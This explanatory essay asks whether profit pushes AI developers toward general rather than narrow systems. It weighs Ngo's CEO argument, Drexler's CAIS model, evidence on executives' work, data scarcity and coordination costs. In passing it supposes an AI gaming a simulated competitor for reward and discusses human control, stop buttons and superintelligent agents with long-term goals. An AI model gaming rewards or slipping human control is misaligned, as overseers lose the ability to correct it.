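# Why economic incentives might push AI developers toward general rather than narrow systems

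## The argument, its premises and its terms

Most AI systems of the 2010s did one task, such as recognising faces, translating between languages or playing Go. A firm that wanted another ability usually had to train another system. The largest AI developers have since put most of their money into systems that do many tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write, translate, program and answer questions without separate training for each.

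One of several explanations researchers give for the shift from narrow to general AI systems is economic. Some of the most valuable work people do draws on a broad understanding of the world, and nobody has enough data to train a machine on that work directly. A company that wants to automate it will have to build a machine that learns broadly and applies its skills to new tasks, so companies will have a financial incentive to build general systems rather than narrow ones.

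The main illustration, the job of a chief executive, comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Ngo, who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, lists some of a chief executive's tasks, such as setting the company's strategic direction, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. None of these looks hopeless for a machine, taken alone. But Ngo argues that doing any of them well depends on facts far outside the task, including the company's industry, size, location and culture, its relationships with competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over the next few decades. For example, a speech that suits a family manufacturer fighting off a takeover would not suit a bank under investigation.

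Ngo considers two possible sources of training data: simulation and the record of what real chief executives have done. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because a computer can reproduce everything that matters about the game. But he thinks a company's situation is close to impossible to simulate in bulk, because it involves so much of the world. There have also been far too few real chief executives to supply the data, since the learning methods behind game-playing programs often need billions of training steps even on much simpler tasks.

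He thinks direct training might be possible with an enormous research effort and help from narrow systems. But he expects developers to succeed much sooner by training AI on other tasks that have plenty of data and build useful cognitive skills, even if those tasks look nothing like running a company. His example is an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world. Even if the simulation is very unlike the real world, the agent may pick up habits of planning and learning that let it adapt quickly to real work. He cites humans as a precedent. Neither evolution nor childhood trained anyone to make boardroom decisions, yet some people become good chief executives with fairly little further training. Ngo thinks roughly the same is true of entrepreneurs, policymakers and the scientists who reshape their fields.

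The argument covers only jobs of this sort. Where data is plentiful, Ngo expected direct training to produce self-driving cars and possibly to handle most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. In mathematics, general language models have since done much of what he thought direct training might do. He had made a similar concession in a 2019 blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, where he suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as a person does.

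### Narrow, general and what lies between

A *narrow system* is built and trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A *general system* handles many different tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that learn from large amounts of data to perform a variety of tasks from systems that specialise in one function or domain. This distinction can be hard to apply. The report counts models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks, although most people would call such models specialised.

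Ngo's own terms classify ways of building AI rather than finished systems. In the *task-based approach*, developers make AI good at each task by optimising it for that task. He compares this to electricity, which is a very general technology, but engineers still had to design a separate application for each use. In the *generalisation-based approach*, developers make AI that can handle new tasks with little or no task-specific training by drawing on earlier experience. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned only to predict the next word in a text, and then did well on a range of language tests for which OpenAI had not trained it.

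Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum because people can divide up tasks in more than one way. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. If it then plays humans, whose strategies and styles differ from its own, an observer could call this the same task or a second task to which AlphaZero has generalised. Either description works because self-play and human play are so alike. The generalisation Ngo has in mind for AI chief executives is much greater, from data-rich tasks to work that hardly resembles them, and he thought the reinforcement learning systems of 2020 were nowhere near capable of it.

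Four terms from machine learning recur in this debate. *Pretraining* is the first, broad stage of training, usually on a very large body of text and other data. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of data, for a particular use. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward rather than from examples of right answers. *Transfer* is improvement at one task from training on another, and the generalisation-based approach depends on it.

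A developer who pretrains a model and then fine-tunes it is using both of Ngo's approaches. The argument in the forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* depends on this point. The post revisits *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which Drexler expects many task-focused systems to provide together whatever a general agent could. The post's author got the impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, and thinks the report neglected foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. A contract-checking tool that a software firm makes by fine-tuning a foundation model, for example, has a narrow use but a general origin. The origin probably matters more for a question about incentives, since somebody had to find the pretraining worth paying for.

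### Five premises

To get from the chief executive to a claim about what profit favours, one needs five premises:

1. Some very valuable jobs need a broad understanding of business and society.
2. Data from which a system could learn those jobs directly is scarce.
3. Nobody can split those jobs among narrow systems at a competitive cost.
4. Skills that a system learns on data-rich tasks carry over to those jobs.
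5. For the people who decide what to build, the returns from a general system exceed the cost of making it general.

The premises about scarce data and about splitting jobs each rule out a cheaper way of doing the job. With enough data, a company could just train a narrow system to be an executive. If decomposition worked (splitting a job into parts for separate systems, then combining the results), the company could buy separate systems for hiring, strategy and speechwriting and connect them. In his 2019 post, Ngo doubted that decomposition would be competitive. He argued that many complex tasks cannot be divided cleanly, and that developers who insist that every module do a job people can specify will lose to developers who let a system learn its own internal divisions.

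The outcome depends on which premise fails. If an executive's work can be split cheaply among narrow systems, it still gets automated, but the profit goes to the developers of those systems. If skills don't carry over, nobody automates such jobs for some time, and developers make their money on easier ones. The claim that a job *needs* breadth also calls for caution. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, notes from 2021, starts from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need.

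Incentives enter the argument through the premise about returns and costs, which Ngo does not argue for in the chief-executive passage. There he forecasts that the generalisation-based approach will produce systems that can do broad jobs well before anyone gets direct training to work. He does not ask who would pay for such a system, or whether narrow tools for easier jobs would earn more. The first technique to work can still be a poor investment, just as Concorde worked but sold to only two airlines.

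Ngo makes a more directly economic argument in the 2019 post. People use most of the same faculties for most of what they do, so if many AI services need similar faculties, it would probably be cheaper to unify them, and a unified system that picked up new tasks quickly would save the expense of retraining. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he added a technical reason: training works very well when a single feedback signal adjusts a whole system at once, because all the parts learn to work together. He therefore expects one such system to be much more efficient than many separate systems working together. Neither source estimates how large the saving would be.

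The 2019 post also uses the example of a chief executive, but there narrow services arrive first. One AI gives strategic advice that the chief executive cannot improve on, and another carries it out at least as well as the chief executive could, so the company no longer has a reason to employ a person in the role. Ngo then expects the narrow AIs to consolidate into one system that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. The pressure towards generality in 2019 comes from removing people from a chain of narrow tools that already works, whereas in 2020 it comes from the failure of narrow training to produce an AI that can do the chief executive's job at all. Both arguments end with a general system, but they differ on which products companies will sell before then.

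*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to stating the premise about returns outright. It argues that people are likely to create AI systems with general problem-solving abilities because such systems will be useful, and that generality is part of what makes an advanced system uniquely valuable, since it saves people effort. This leaves open whether generality is worth its cost, which also depends on what a set of narrow systems would cost.

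### Two arguments that resemble it

A 2025 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate when they call general AI inevitable. Both claims are easy to mistake for the incentive argument but differ from it.

The essay's argument for "technical inevitability" rests on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If this is right, a company that wanted only better next-word prediction may end up with a general system even if it has no use for one. The incentive argument, by contrast, depends on someone wanting what generality brings and paying for it.

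In practice the two support each other. If generality comes free with scale, the premise about returns is easier to satisfy, because the extra cost of generality shrinks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that nobody can predict which applications of a large model will succeed, but capability across many tasks rises smoothly with scale, so a developer can base its expected returns on the broad average. This gives a company a commercial reason to build general models that doesn't depend on the premises about broad jobs, scarce data and splitting. Anyone who studies why companies invested in large models has to consider it as a rival explanation.

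The essay's other claim, socioeconomic inevitability, is that competition pushes companies to build general AI because someone else will if they don't. The author treats this as a coordination problem, which governance might solve, whereas no agreement among companies would stop generality from emerging if it emerges from scale. Competition can also push a company to build a system it expects to lose money on. When Filan asked why people would press ahead with a system they had good reason to fear, Ngo suggested that they might not believe the arguments, or might worry about economic or geopolitical rivals. A rough way to distinguish competitive pressure from expected profit is to ask whether a developer with no rivals would still choose to build a general system. It would if the returns exceeded the costs.

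The test is rough because profit depends partly on rivals. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) covers the parallel question of why systems might become more agentic, meaning that they pursue goals with little supervision. It distinguishes economic and military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, a lack of regulatory barriers, and agency that emerges without anyone designing it. But even its economic incentive involves competition, since those who deploy more agentic systems *than their competitors* would probably profit more. Joseph Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation are that these abilities are useful, that building them in may be the most efficient way to get useful AI with available techniques, and that they may be a by-product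 of sophistication. This usage suits a forecast of which systems will exist, but it is too broad for asking whether profit favours generality, because it counts a side effect as an incentive.

The LessWrong essay also describes the "meta-solver" argument, which holds that building one general intelligence and letting it solve every other problem will be easier than solving the problems one by one. This is a much stronger claim than Ngo's, which requires general systems to beat narrow ones only on tasks with too little data for direct training. His claim is compatible with using a narrow system to drive a car.

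### Breadth and generality

The essay mainly objects that people who argue for generality are nearly always arguing for particular capabilities. A later copy is titled *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, which states the objection more plainly. The essay proposes a subtraction test: if separate narrow models gave us everything AGI promises, would we lose anything? The incentive argument can hold even if the answer is no, since a company that buys an automated executive has no reason to care whether the system is general internally. The argument still leads to general systems because, if its premises about data and splitting are right, nobody can make the narrow version.

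The essay compares two hypothetical systems to separate breadth from generality. System A has 1,000 specific capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has 100, but they extend to new domains slightly outside what it trained on. The author thinks their relative value depends on whether B can keep going, using each new domain to get into a neighbouring one. If it can, B has something powerful, but if it stops after one step, A may well be the better system.

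The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* illustrates the difference with DeepMind's MuZero, which can play 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th. MuZero is even narrower than the post suggests, because DeepMind trained it afresh on each game. The training method works across many games, but each resulting player is narrow.

Definitions of generality differ on this point. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. System A easily meets this definition. The paper also considers defining generality by revenue, and notes that this would make Aladdin, the trading system of the investment firm BlackRock, more general than a language model. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and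 artificial intelligence*, instead separate generality from capability. Any agent with limited resources fails at some level of difficulty, so they treat generality as comprehensive performance up to that level. If one student answers every easy question in an exam and no hard ones, and another answers half of each, their marks are equal, but the first is more general by this definition.

Ngo described generality to Filan in three ways: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thinks they belong together because a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not when settings vary, data is scarce or tasks take a long time, all of which are true of a chief executive's job.

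So the premise about carrying skills over requires something like System B, and one that can use its skills on tasks very different from those it learned them on. The premise about returns doesn't require this, because a developer could do very well selling System A to customers with a thousand different routine tasks, without automating the work of any chief executive. High revenue from a broad product is therefore evidence that breadth is profitable, but only weak evidence that skills from data-rich tasks transfer to the jobs Ngo had in mind.

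## What running a large company requires and how little data there is on it

When Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School began to study how chief executives work, "we had little understanding of what CEOs actually do," Porter recalls in McKinsey's *How do CEOs manage their time?* They studied the question for more than a decade. They recruited 27 people from a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, whose companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant logged the executive's time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for three months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*. The logs covered about 60,000 hours in total.

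According to BloombergQuint, these executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings. They spent 55% of that meeting time with senior people from their own companies and only 3% with customers. Porter and Nohria also asked each executive to describe an agenda, then measured how much time the executive spent on it. The average was 43%, but Murray (2018) reports a range from 14% to 80%, so people with the same title spent their time very differently.

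Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, studied far more people for a much shorter time: 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. For one week, interviewers phoned each executive or an assistant every morning to ask about the day's plans, and every evening to ask what had happened. They noted what each activity was, how far ahead the executive had planned it, how many people took part and which functions they came from, such as finance, marketing or suppliers. The average executive spent 70% of the week interacting with other people, and most of the rest travelling or preparing for those interactions. Emergencies took up 4%. The median firm had 300 employees and $35 million in sales, so the results are only a rough guide to a company with revenue in the billions.

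The economists then used an algorithm to find which activities tended to occur together in the diaries, and it identified two patterns. Executives they call "managers" visit plants and hold one-on-one meetings, often with production staff or suppliers. "Leaders" spend more time with other top executives, in meetings that bring several functions together. Most executives fell between the two. Leaders were more common in larger firms, in multinationals, and in industries with a lot of research or little routine work.

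This is some evidence that certain executive jobs need breadth, since someone settling a question between finance, engineering and sales has to follow all three. But the evidence is indirect, because the diaries record only that the heads of finance and marketing were in the room, and nobody measured how much the chief executive understood of what they said.

The evidence that the job is valuable is more direct. Firms whose executives were one standard deviation closer to the leader pattern had 7% higher sales, after adjusting for labour, capital and other standard firm characteristics. Among 196 firms with public pay data, the same difference was associated with about $3 million more profit at a firm of median size, but only $47,000 more pay for the executive. These are correlations, and good firms might attract leaders. But Bandiera and colleagues found that a firm's performance before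 it appointed an executive did not predict which type it would get.

### Whether the job needs breadth

If companies need executives with broad experience, they should be willing to pay more for them. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos tested this in *Generalists versus Specialists* (2012), using the résumés of 4,451 chief executives who ran companies in the S&P 1,500, an index of US shares, between 1993 and 2007. They scored the breadth of each executive's experience by counting past positions, firms and industries, and by checking whether the executive had run another company or worked for a conglomerate. Executives above the median score earned 19% more than those below it, or nearly a million dollars a year. The difference was larger when a firm wanted someone to carry out a restructuring or an acquisition, and in industries that had been through regulatory and technological shocks, such as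 telecoms. This is consistent with breadth mattering most when a company's situation is changing.

The premium was about as important in well-governed firms as in badly governed ones, which is evidence against the explanation that executives with long careers are just better at getting money out of weak boards. A more serious difficulty is that breadth also improves a person's bargaining position. Someone whose skills are useful at many firms can threaten to leave more credibly than someone who knows only one firm. The generalist could therefore earn more even if both were equally good at the job.

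Custódio and colleagues found no significant relationship between the breadth of an executive's experience and the firm's performance. Their later paper, *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?* (2019), did find that firms with generalist chief executives produce more patents. So boards seem to value breadth, especially during upheaval, but it is much less clear that companies do worse without it.

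Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists at Harvard, argued in a 2022 essay that raw cognitive ability brings limited returns in running a company and in long-term planning generally. They inferred this from their observation that chief executives don't have the very highest IQs. If they are right, a more intelligent machine would have little advantage over a human executive, and companies would have less reason to pay for one.

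One commenter on the essay replied that competent executives are still quite intelligent, but that the best ones need not have the best test scores, because cognitive ability comes in several forms that correlate only modestly. Boards also make mistakes in choosing executives, and much of an executive's performance comes from experience. The commenter thought that executives' high pay and transferable skills were some evidence that ability does matter.

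The reply is convincing about IQ, which is a poor test of how well someone can run a large company. But the premise is about breadth of understanding, and the comment about experience is the most relevant to that. If good executives owe a lot to their years in business, a machine will need some substitute for that experience.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* suggests a different objection. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is held by people familiar with a particular place and time, and that no central authority could collect it all. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Something similar may be true within a large company. For example, the head of an airline probably doesn't know why flights from one airport keep leaving late, and a sensible one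 leaves the problem to somebody who does. If most decisions are like this, the top job requires less understanding than Ngo supposes and more skill in choosing whom to trust.

However, prices coordinate much less inside a company, so people have to do the coordinating. Bandiera and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase, who thought the entrepreneur's main task was to coordinate what prices cannot, and the hours that executives spend in meetings fit his view. Suppose the head of engineering wants to delay a product and the head of sales warns that customers will leave. The chief executive needs to understand both fields well enough to tell a good argument from a self-serving one, but doesn't need to know everything they know. Hayek's argument makes a large store of facts less important for executives, but they still need breadth to ask good questions and judge the answers.

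Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have recently argued that AI could change Hayek's conclusion, because it can turn knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads into data and process much more of it in one place. Companies might then move decisions from local staff to head office, where a broad understanding would become more valuable. The argument is theoretical and depends on somebody recording the local knowledge.

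### How much data there is

Studies of executives' time contain far less data than the billions of training steps Ngo had in mind. The diaries that Bandiera and colleagues collected cover 225,721 quarter-hours. Porter and Nohria's 60,000 hours add about 240,000 more, including time the executives spent asleep. If each quarter-hour counted as one training step, the two studies together would supply about 466,000 steps, less than 0.05% of a billion.

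Researchers chose these samples for their own purposes, and a determined developer could record far more. Suppose it logged every working quarter-hour of 500 chief executives, each working 50 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. It would collect 5 million steps a year and take 200 years to reach a billion. At that rate, direct training from scratch looks hopeless. A system that already had useful skills might need far fewer steps, which is why Ngo proposes transfer learning as the remedy.

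The economists ran into a small version of the same problem. The features they recorded combined into 4,253 distinct kinds of activity, too many to analyse one by one with 1,114 executives. They dropped every kind that appeared in fewer than 30 diaries, which left 654, and then scored each executive on a single scale from manager to leader. Allowing for up to 20 patterns instead of two hardly improved their ability to explain firms' performance. This was a reasonable way to do research, but a machine running a company couldn't ignore situations just because they were rare.

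### Why the results teach so little

A quarter-hour in an office is also much less informative than a move in a game. A program that plays Go against itself learns who won as soon as the game ends. Bandiera and colleagues compared the results of 204 firms, the only ones with suitable accounts, before and after a new chief executive arrived, and found that the new executive took three years to make a difference. By then the executive has made many decisions, and no one can tell from the accounts which of them helped.

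In Go, a program can also return to an earlier position and try a different move. A company that turns down an acquisition never finds out what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Even if the other firm later collapses under a different owner, that doesn't show what would have happened, because that owner probably paid a different price and made different decisions.

What works at one firm may also fail at another. The economists' model fits the data best if some firms need leaders and others need managers, and they estimate that 17% of firms have the wrong type. A system that learned only that leaders do better on average would give bad advice to firms that need managers. Imitating successful executives is risky too, because a diary doesn't capture traits such as charisma or vision. The economists warn that someone without the right traits might do worse acting like a leader than acting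 like a manager.

Luck makes all of this harder, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a strategy adds 2 percentage points to a company's annual return, and that returns vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers get half of a group of companies to adopt the strategy, chosen at random, and compare the two halves. The number of firm-years they need in each half (one firm-year is one company's result for one year) is

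n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 2)² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 is the standard value for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The researchers would need about 7,000 firm-years in all, or 14 years of results from 500 large firms. If the strategy added only 1 point, they would need four times as many firm-years, or about 56 years of results from the same number of firms.

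That example covers one strategy and assumes conditions that real companies never provide. Boards choose strategies that they think will suit their firm, so it is hard to separate the strategy's effect from the firm's. A recession also hits hundreds of companies at once, so their results are not independent. Custódio and colleagues had 21,909 firm-years of data, three times the total in the example, and used them mainly to test one broad distinction between executives.

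On the other hand, annual returns are an unusually noisy measure. Bandiera and colleagues instead used sales, adjusted for the size of the workforce, to find their correlation with 920 firms. Many business decisions also get quick feedback. An online shop that changes a price can see what happens to orders within days, and can repeat the experiment as often as it likes. Data is therefore scarcest for large, infrequent choices, such as whether to enter a new market or buy a rival. A narrow system could learn to set prices directly from quick feedback, but we can infer little from this about whether it could learn to set a company's direction.

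### Where more data might come from

One objection is that people have written a great deal about management. Companies publish annual reports and regulatory filings, business schools write case studies, and historians write about how firms rose and fell. Companies also have huge archives of emails, which record some decisions as people made them. A model that read all of this would learn a lot about how executives think and what tends to go wrong.

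An AI system trained to run a large company would have trouble learning which decisions were good. A case study covers only what the company did, and its author usually knows how the story ended. Most emails are private, and much of an executive's work happens in conversations that leave no written trace unless somebody records them. In *Time check* (2019), an interview with the Spanish business school IESE, Nohria gives the example of noticing that a colleague seemed unhappy after a meeting and stopping by their office to ask if everything is fine. A company could record more of what its executives say, but it would still see only the outcome of each decision it made, not what the alternatives would have led to.

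The objection also gives little support to the case for narrow systems. Company histories and regulatory filings contain few examples of someone doing the job, so a narrow system could not learn it directly from them. A model that has to read about law, politics, technology and psychology to run a company is already close to the kind of general system the argument predicts.

Simulated companies could provide unlimited practice. Even a crude simulation might teach a system to avoid running out of cash when orders fluctuate. But practice at strategy is useful only to the extent that the simulated customers, competitors and regulators behave like real ones. If a simulated competitor never cuts its prices, for example, the system could earn rewards with tricks that work only against such a competitor. A developer who wanted more realistic competitors would probably use a general language model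 to play them, so even a narrow system built to run companies would then depend on a general one for its training.

The most promising reply is that AI systems can pool their experience. Drexler gives the example of Tesla, which was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware when he wrote, and could use the experience of many cars to improve the software in all of them. With N systems, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and each system's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N. Pooling also reduces the human supervision needed per system. A single system that needed human advice the first time it met each common situation might not be worth using, but thousands of systems can share the advice given to one.

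An AI system that advised thousands of companies could learn from far more decisions than any human executive makes in a career, and its developer could pass what it learned on to a new customer at almost no cost.

But there are far fewer large companies than cars, and the 14-year estimate above already assumes that researchers can perfectly pool the results of 500 large firms. Pooling also can't shorten the wait for results. A thousand cars can gain a thousand hours of driving experience in an hour, but if a strategy takes three years to affect a company's accounts, a thousand companies trying it would still have to wait three years. Many companies would also be reluctant to let a supplier learn from their plans if their competitors used the same system.

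A developer might try to make up for this by having an AI learn from small firms, but that experience would help it run a large one only if it could apply what it had learned to a rather different job. Small firms are plentiful, and the commercial database from which Bandiera and colleagues drew their sample covers more than 200 million companies. However, Drexler's claim is about systems that "share similar tasks", and the diaries suggest that the job of running a firm changes as the firm grows, with less time spent on the factory floor and more on coordinating other executives.

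## Whether broad jobs can be split among narrow systems

A company that can't train a system on a chief executive's whole job might still automate the job in pieces. Some pieces, such as setting prices, have plenty of training data. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for splitting work this way, in a model he called *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS.

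### Drexler's case for services

Drexler starts from what customers pay for, such as a system that drives a car or cares for a patient. They judge it by how well and reliably it does so, and by how much time, money and effort it takes to get. He then points out that no single service needs every competence an AI system could have; a theorem prover, for example, doesn't need to steer a car. Some tasks recur across many fields, such as applying the laws of physics or respecting limits on acceptable behaviour, and developers can reuse well-tested components for those.

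Customers will also keep asking for new services. In the CAIS model, another service develops them. It works out what the customer wants, then designs, tests and deploys a system and improves it from feedback. Together, the existing services and the development service can eventually do anything a general agent could, and Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI. He therefore concludes that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". A general agent would do the same work, but the development process would be hidden inside the product, making it harder for engineers to test parts separately or have independent systems check each other.

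The claim about competences is true but too weak to refute the incentive argument. A supermarket chain's chief executive doesn't need to know protein chemistry, but does need to understand law, finance, logistics, politics and what shoppers want. If a customer ordered an automated chief executive, the development service would face the same shortage of data as a human developer. It could avoid the shortage by starting from components already competent in business, but someone would first have to build components that broad.

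Drexler does not object to broad components. He argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows about the world. His example is machine translation, where developers already train on open-ended text and broad knowledge of the world can improve the result. A person translates a contract better if they know how companies work, and the same is presumably true of a machine.

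He argues against building an agent that redesigns itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition to encourage people to build one, but he thinks economic and military competition, which are stronger drives, do not in themselves require it. A language model that drafts contracts and writes software on request, and doesn't redesign itself, would count as a service in his sense. He even says that artificial, intelligent and general agents are surely useful, as long as they are services.

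Drexler and Ngo can both accept a system with very broad knowledge. They disagree about whether a broad job can be divided into bounded tasks that people can specify, and whether narrow systems doing those tasks together can compete with a single system that does the whole job.

### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepted much of the model. In *Comments on CAIS*, the forum version of his 2019 post, he was broadly sympathetic to the prediction that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that all work can be divided among services, and he gave writing the post as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and broad background knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while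 another wrote the essay.

He objected only to modules whose roles people have to specify. The lobes of a human brain also divide its work, but nobody assigned each lobe a known task.

He also expected savings from merging services that need the same abilities. His most important reply was that getting even many excellent modules to perform well together on a new task would require a broad understanding of the world. If he is right, splitting the job moves the need for breadth to the system that coordinates the modules, and the company still has to buy one general system.

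Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written his own summary of Drexler's report, replied in the comments that broad understanding is compatible with services, and also gave translation as the example. He agreed with Ngo's guess that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. That would address the safety worry, since a coordinator can know a lot without having long-term goals of its own. It is a weaker reply to the economic argument, because somebody still has to pay to make a coordinator that understands law, finance and politics well enough to combine advice on all of them, however modest its goals. The premise about splitting fails only if the coordination itself can be split into narrow tasks.

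### Advising and deciding

Drexler also argues that competitive pressures give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions over to AI systems, because people can take advice from the systems and still make the decisions themselves.

Shah defended a version of this. He accepted that machines might take over decisions that need a quick response, as in surgery or combat, but weakly expected people to stay on as chief executives for a long time, with AI advisers doing most of the work. He compared this to using Google Maps, where he almost always follows the directions but checks that they don't take him down a closed road. He did not think an AI chief executive was certain to outcompete a human one, because the human only has to check that the advice makes sense, which need not slow the company down by much.

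Ngo replied that the AI in this arrangement is the chief executive, and the human resembles today's board of directors. He thought that having a person hold "a finger over the stop button" made no real difference. Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

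They were arguing about safety, where it matters a great deal who can stop the system. That matters less to a company deciding what to buy, which needs to know whether a system must be as broad to give good advice as to make good decisions. Ngo thought advising was basically as hard as doing the job, apart from dealing with people. Nearly all of a chief executive's work is cognitive, and it includes handling situations nobody planned for, such as a hurricane hitting a factory.

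Narrow systems seem sufficient for some kinds of advice but not others. An executive who already knows that a decision depends on import duties needs only a tool that covers import duties. An executive who asks whether to enter a country, and then follows the answer as a driver follows a map's directions, needs an adviser that considers everything the executive would have considered. The adviser needs more breadth as the human does less of the thinking. Its answer is also harder to check than a route, because flaws in a ten-year plan are less visible than a closed road. Companies could therefore have good reason to pay for a general adviser even if boards never let a machine make the final decision.

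Keeping a person in charge reduces what the machine has to do. Chief executives spend most of their week with other people, and a human could keep doing that. But an AI adviser that is absent from those conversations needs someone to report them, and that person has to judge which remarks were important.

Ngo suspected that the dispute came down to how far such work can be decomposed. Shah replied, "Agreed that decomposability is the crux."

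### Entering a new country

A supermarket chain deciding whether to expand into a new country could give each part of the question to a separate AI system, as a human company gives each part to a separate department. The details below are invented, but the parts of most large investment decisions are connected in similar ways.

| Subtask | What it needs from the others | What a short summary might leave out |
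|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Likely prices, and the size of shop that planners will allow | Customers want large shops with parking |
| Checking the law | What the shops will sell, how big they will be and who will own them | Permits come quickly only for small shops |
| Planning supply | The number of shops and how close together they will be | Costs are low only if the chain opens at least 40 shops |
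| Predicting rivals' reactions | Which towns the chain will enter first, and how long it can afford to lose money | The largest rival cuts its prices only near its own shops |
| Arranging finance | Every major risk, and which of them could strike together | The demand and supply forecasts both assume a stable currency |

Now each system sends the coordinator a one-line summary. The system covering law reports that foreign chains may open shops, and the forecasting system reports strong demand. Both statements are true, and together they favour going ahead. But customers want large shops and planners are slow to allow them, so the chain can't quickly open the kind of shop that would make money. Each system left out one of these facts because it looked like a detail on its own, and the problem appears only when the two are combined.

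Splitting the facts behind a decision among narrow systems can make each fact useless on its own. In a simplified case, permits favour either large or small shops, customers prefer either large or small shops, all four combinations are equally likely, and entering the market is profitable only if the two match. Someone who knows only what the permits favour, or only what customers prefer, still has a 50% chance of being right about whether to enter, while someone who knows both can be certain. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate teams of AI agents, gives a version with three facts in which knowing two of them still leaves the answer completely open.

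Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a general result about summaries. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that is known about the question, and *M* the messages that somebody writes on the basis of *C*. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who has the full material could write the same messages, throw the rest away and decide as the reader of the messages would. So the best decision from the full material is at least as good as the best decision from the messages.

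The proof assumes that whoever has the full material can use all of it. People can't do this, which is why executives ask for summaries, and Tran and Kiela point out that language models also use long documents imperfectly. A good summary can therefore improve a decision even though it contains less information than the full material.

The coordinator would need some knowledge of planning law and shopping to find this problem through follow-up questions. Asking the legal AI system about large shops would reveal the problem, but the coordinator would first have to identify shop size as something that might matter to both planners and customers. The alternative is to give every system all the material, but then the legal system would have to interpret demand forecasts and would no longer be narrow.

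This argument is weaker for decisions that a company makes repeatedly. A chain that has entered 20 countries probably has a checklist that includes shop size, and a system can follow it without insight. Splitting gets cheaper each time a company makes the same kind of decision, because people learn which facts departments need to share. It remains expensive for new decisions, which also have the least data.

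### What coordination costs

Economists have studied this trade-off since at least Adam Smith, who opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop where ten men divided the steps among themselves and made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith doubted that any of them, working alone and untrained, could have made 20. He also thought that the size of the market limits how far people can divide their work. Dividing pin-making this way makes sense only if the workshop can sell 48,000 pins a day. In the scattered villages of the Scottish Highlands, where the market was small, every farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer.

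Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialization. Developers can sell software worldwide, so even a system for an obscure task may find enough customers. But a system for deciding whether supermarkets should enter one particular country would have very few, and its developer would have to recover the entire cost from them.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in a 1992 paper that the size of the market often doesn't limit how far people specialise. A big American city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, who could divide the field more finely if market size were the only limit. Becker and Murphy put more weight on the cost of coordinating specialists. Output per worker in a team of *n* specialists is roughly the benefit of specialising, B(n), minus the cost of coordination, C(n), so the team should grow only until one more specialist adds as much to the cost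 as to the benefit. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has made the corresponding point that the cost of coordinating several AI systems can outweigh the benefit of specialisation.

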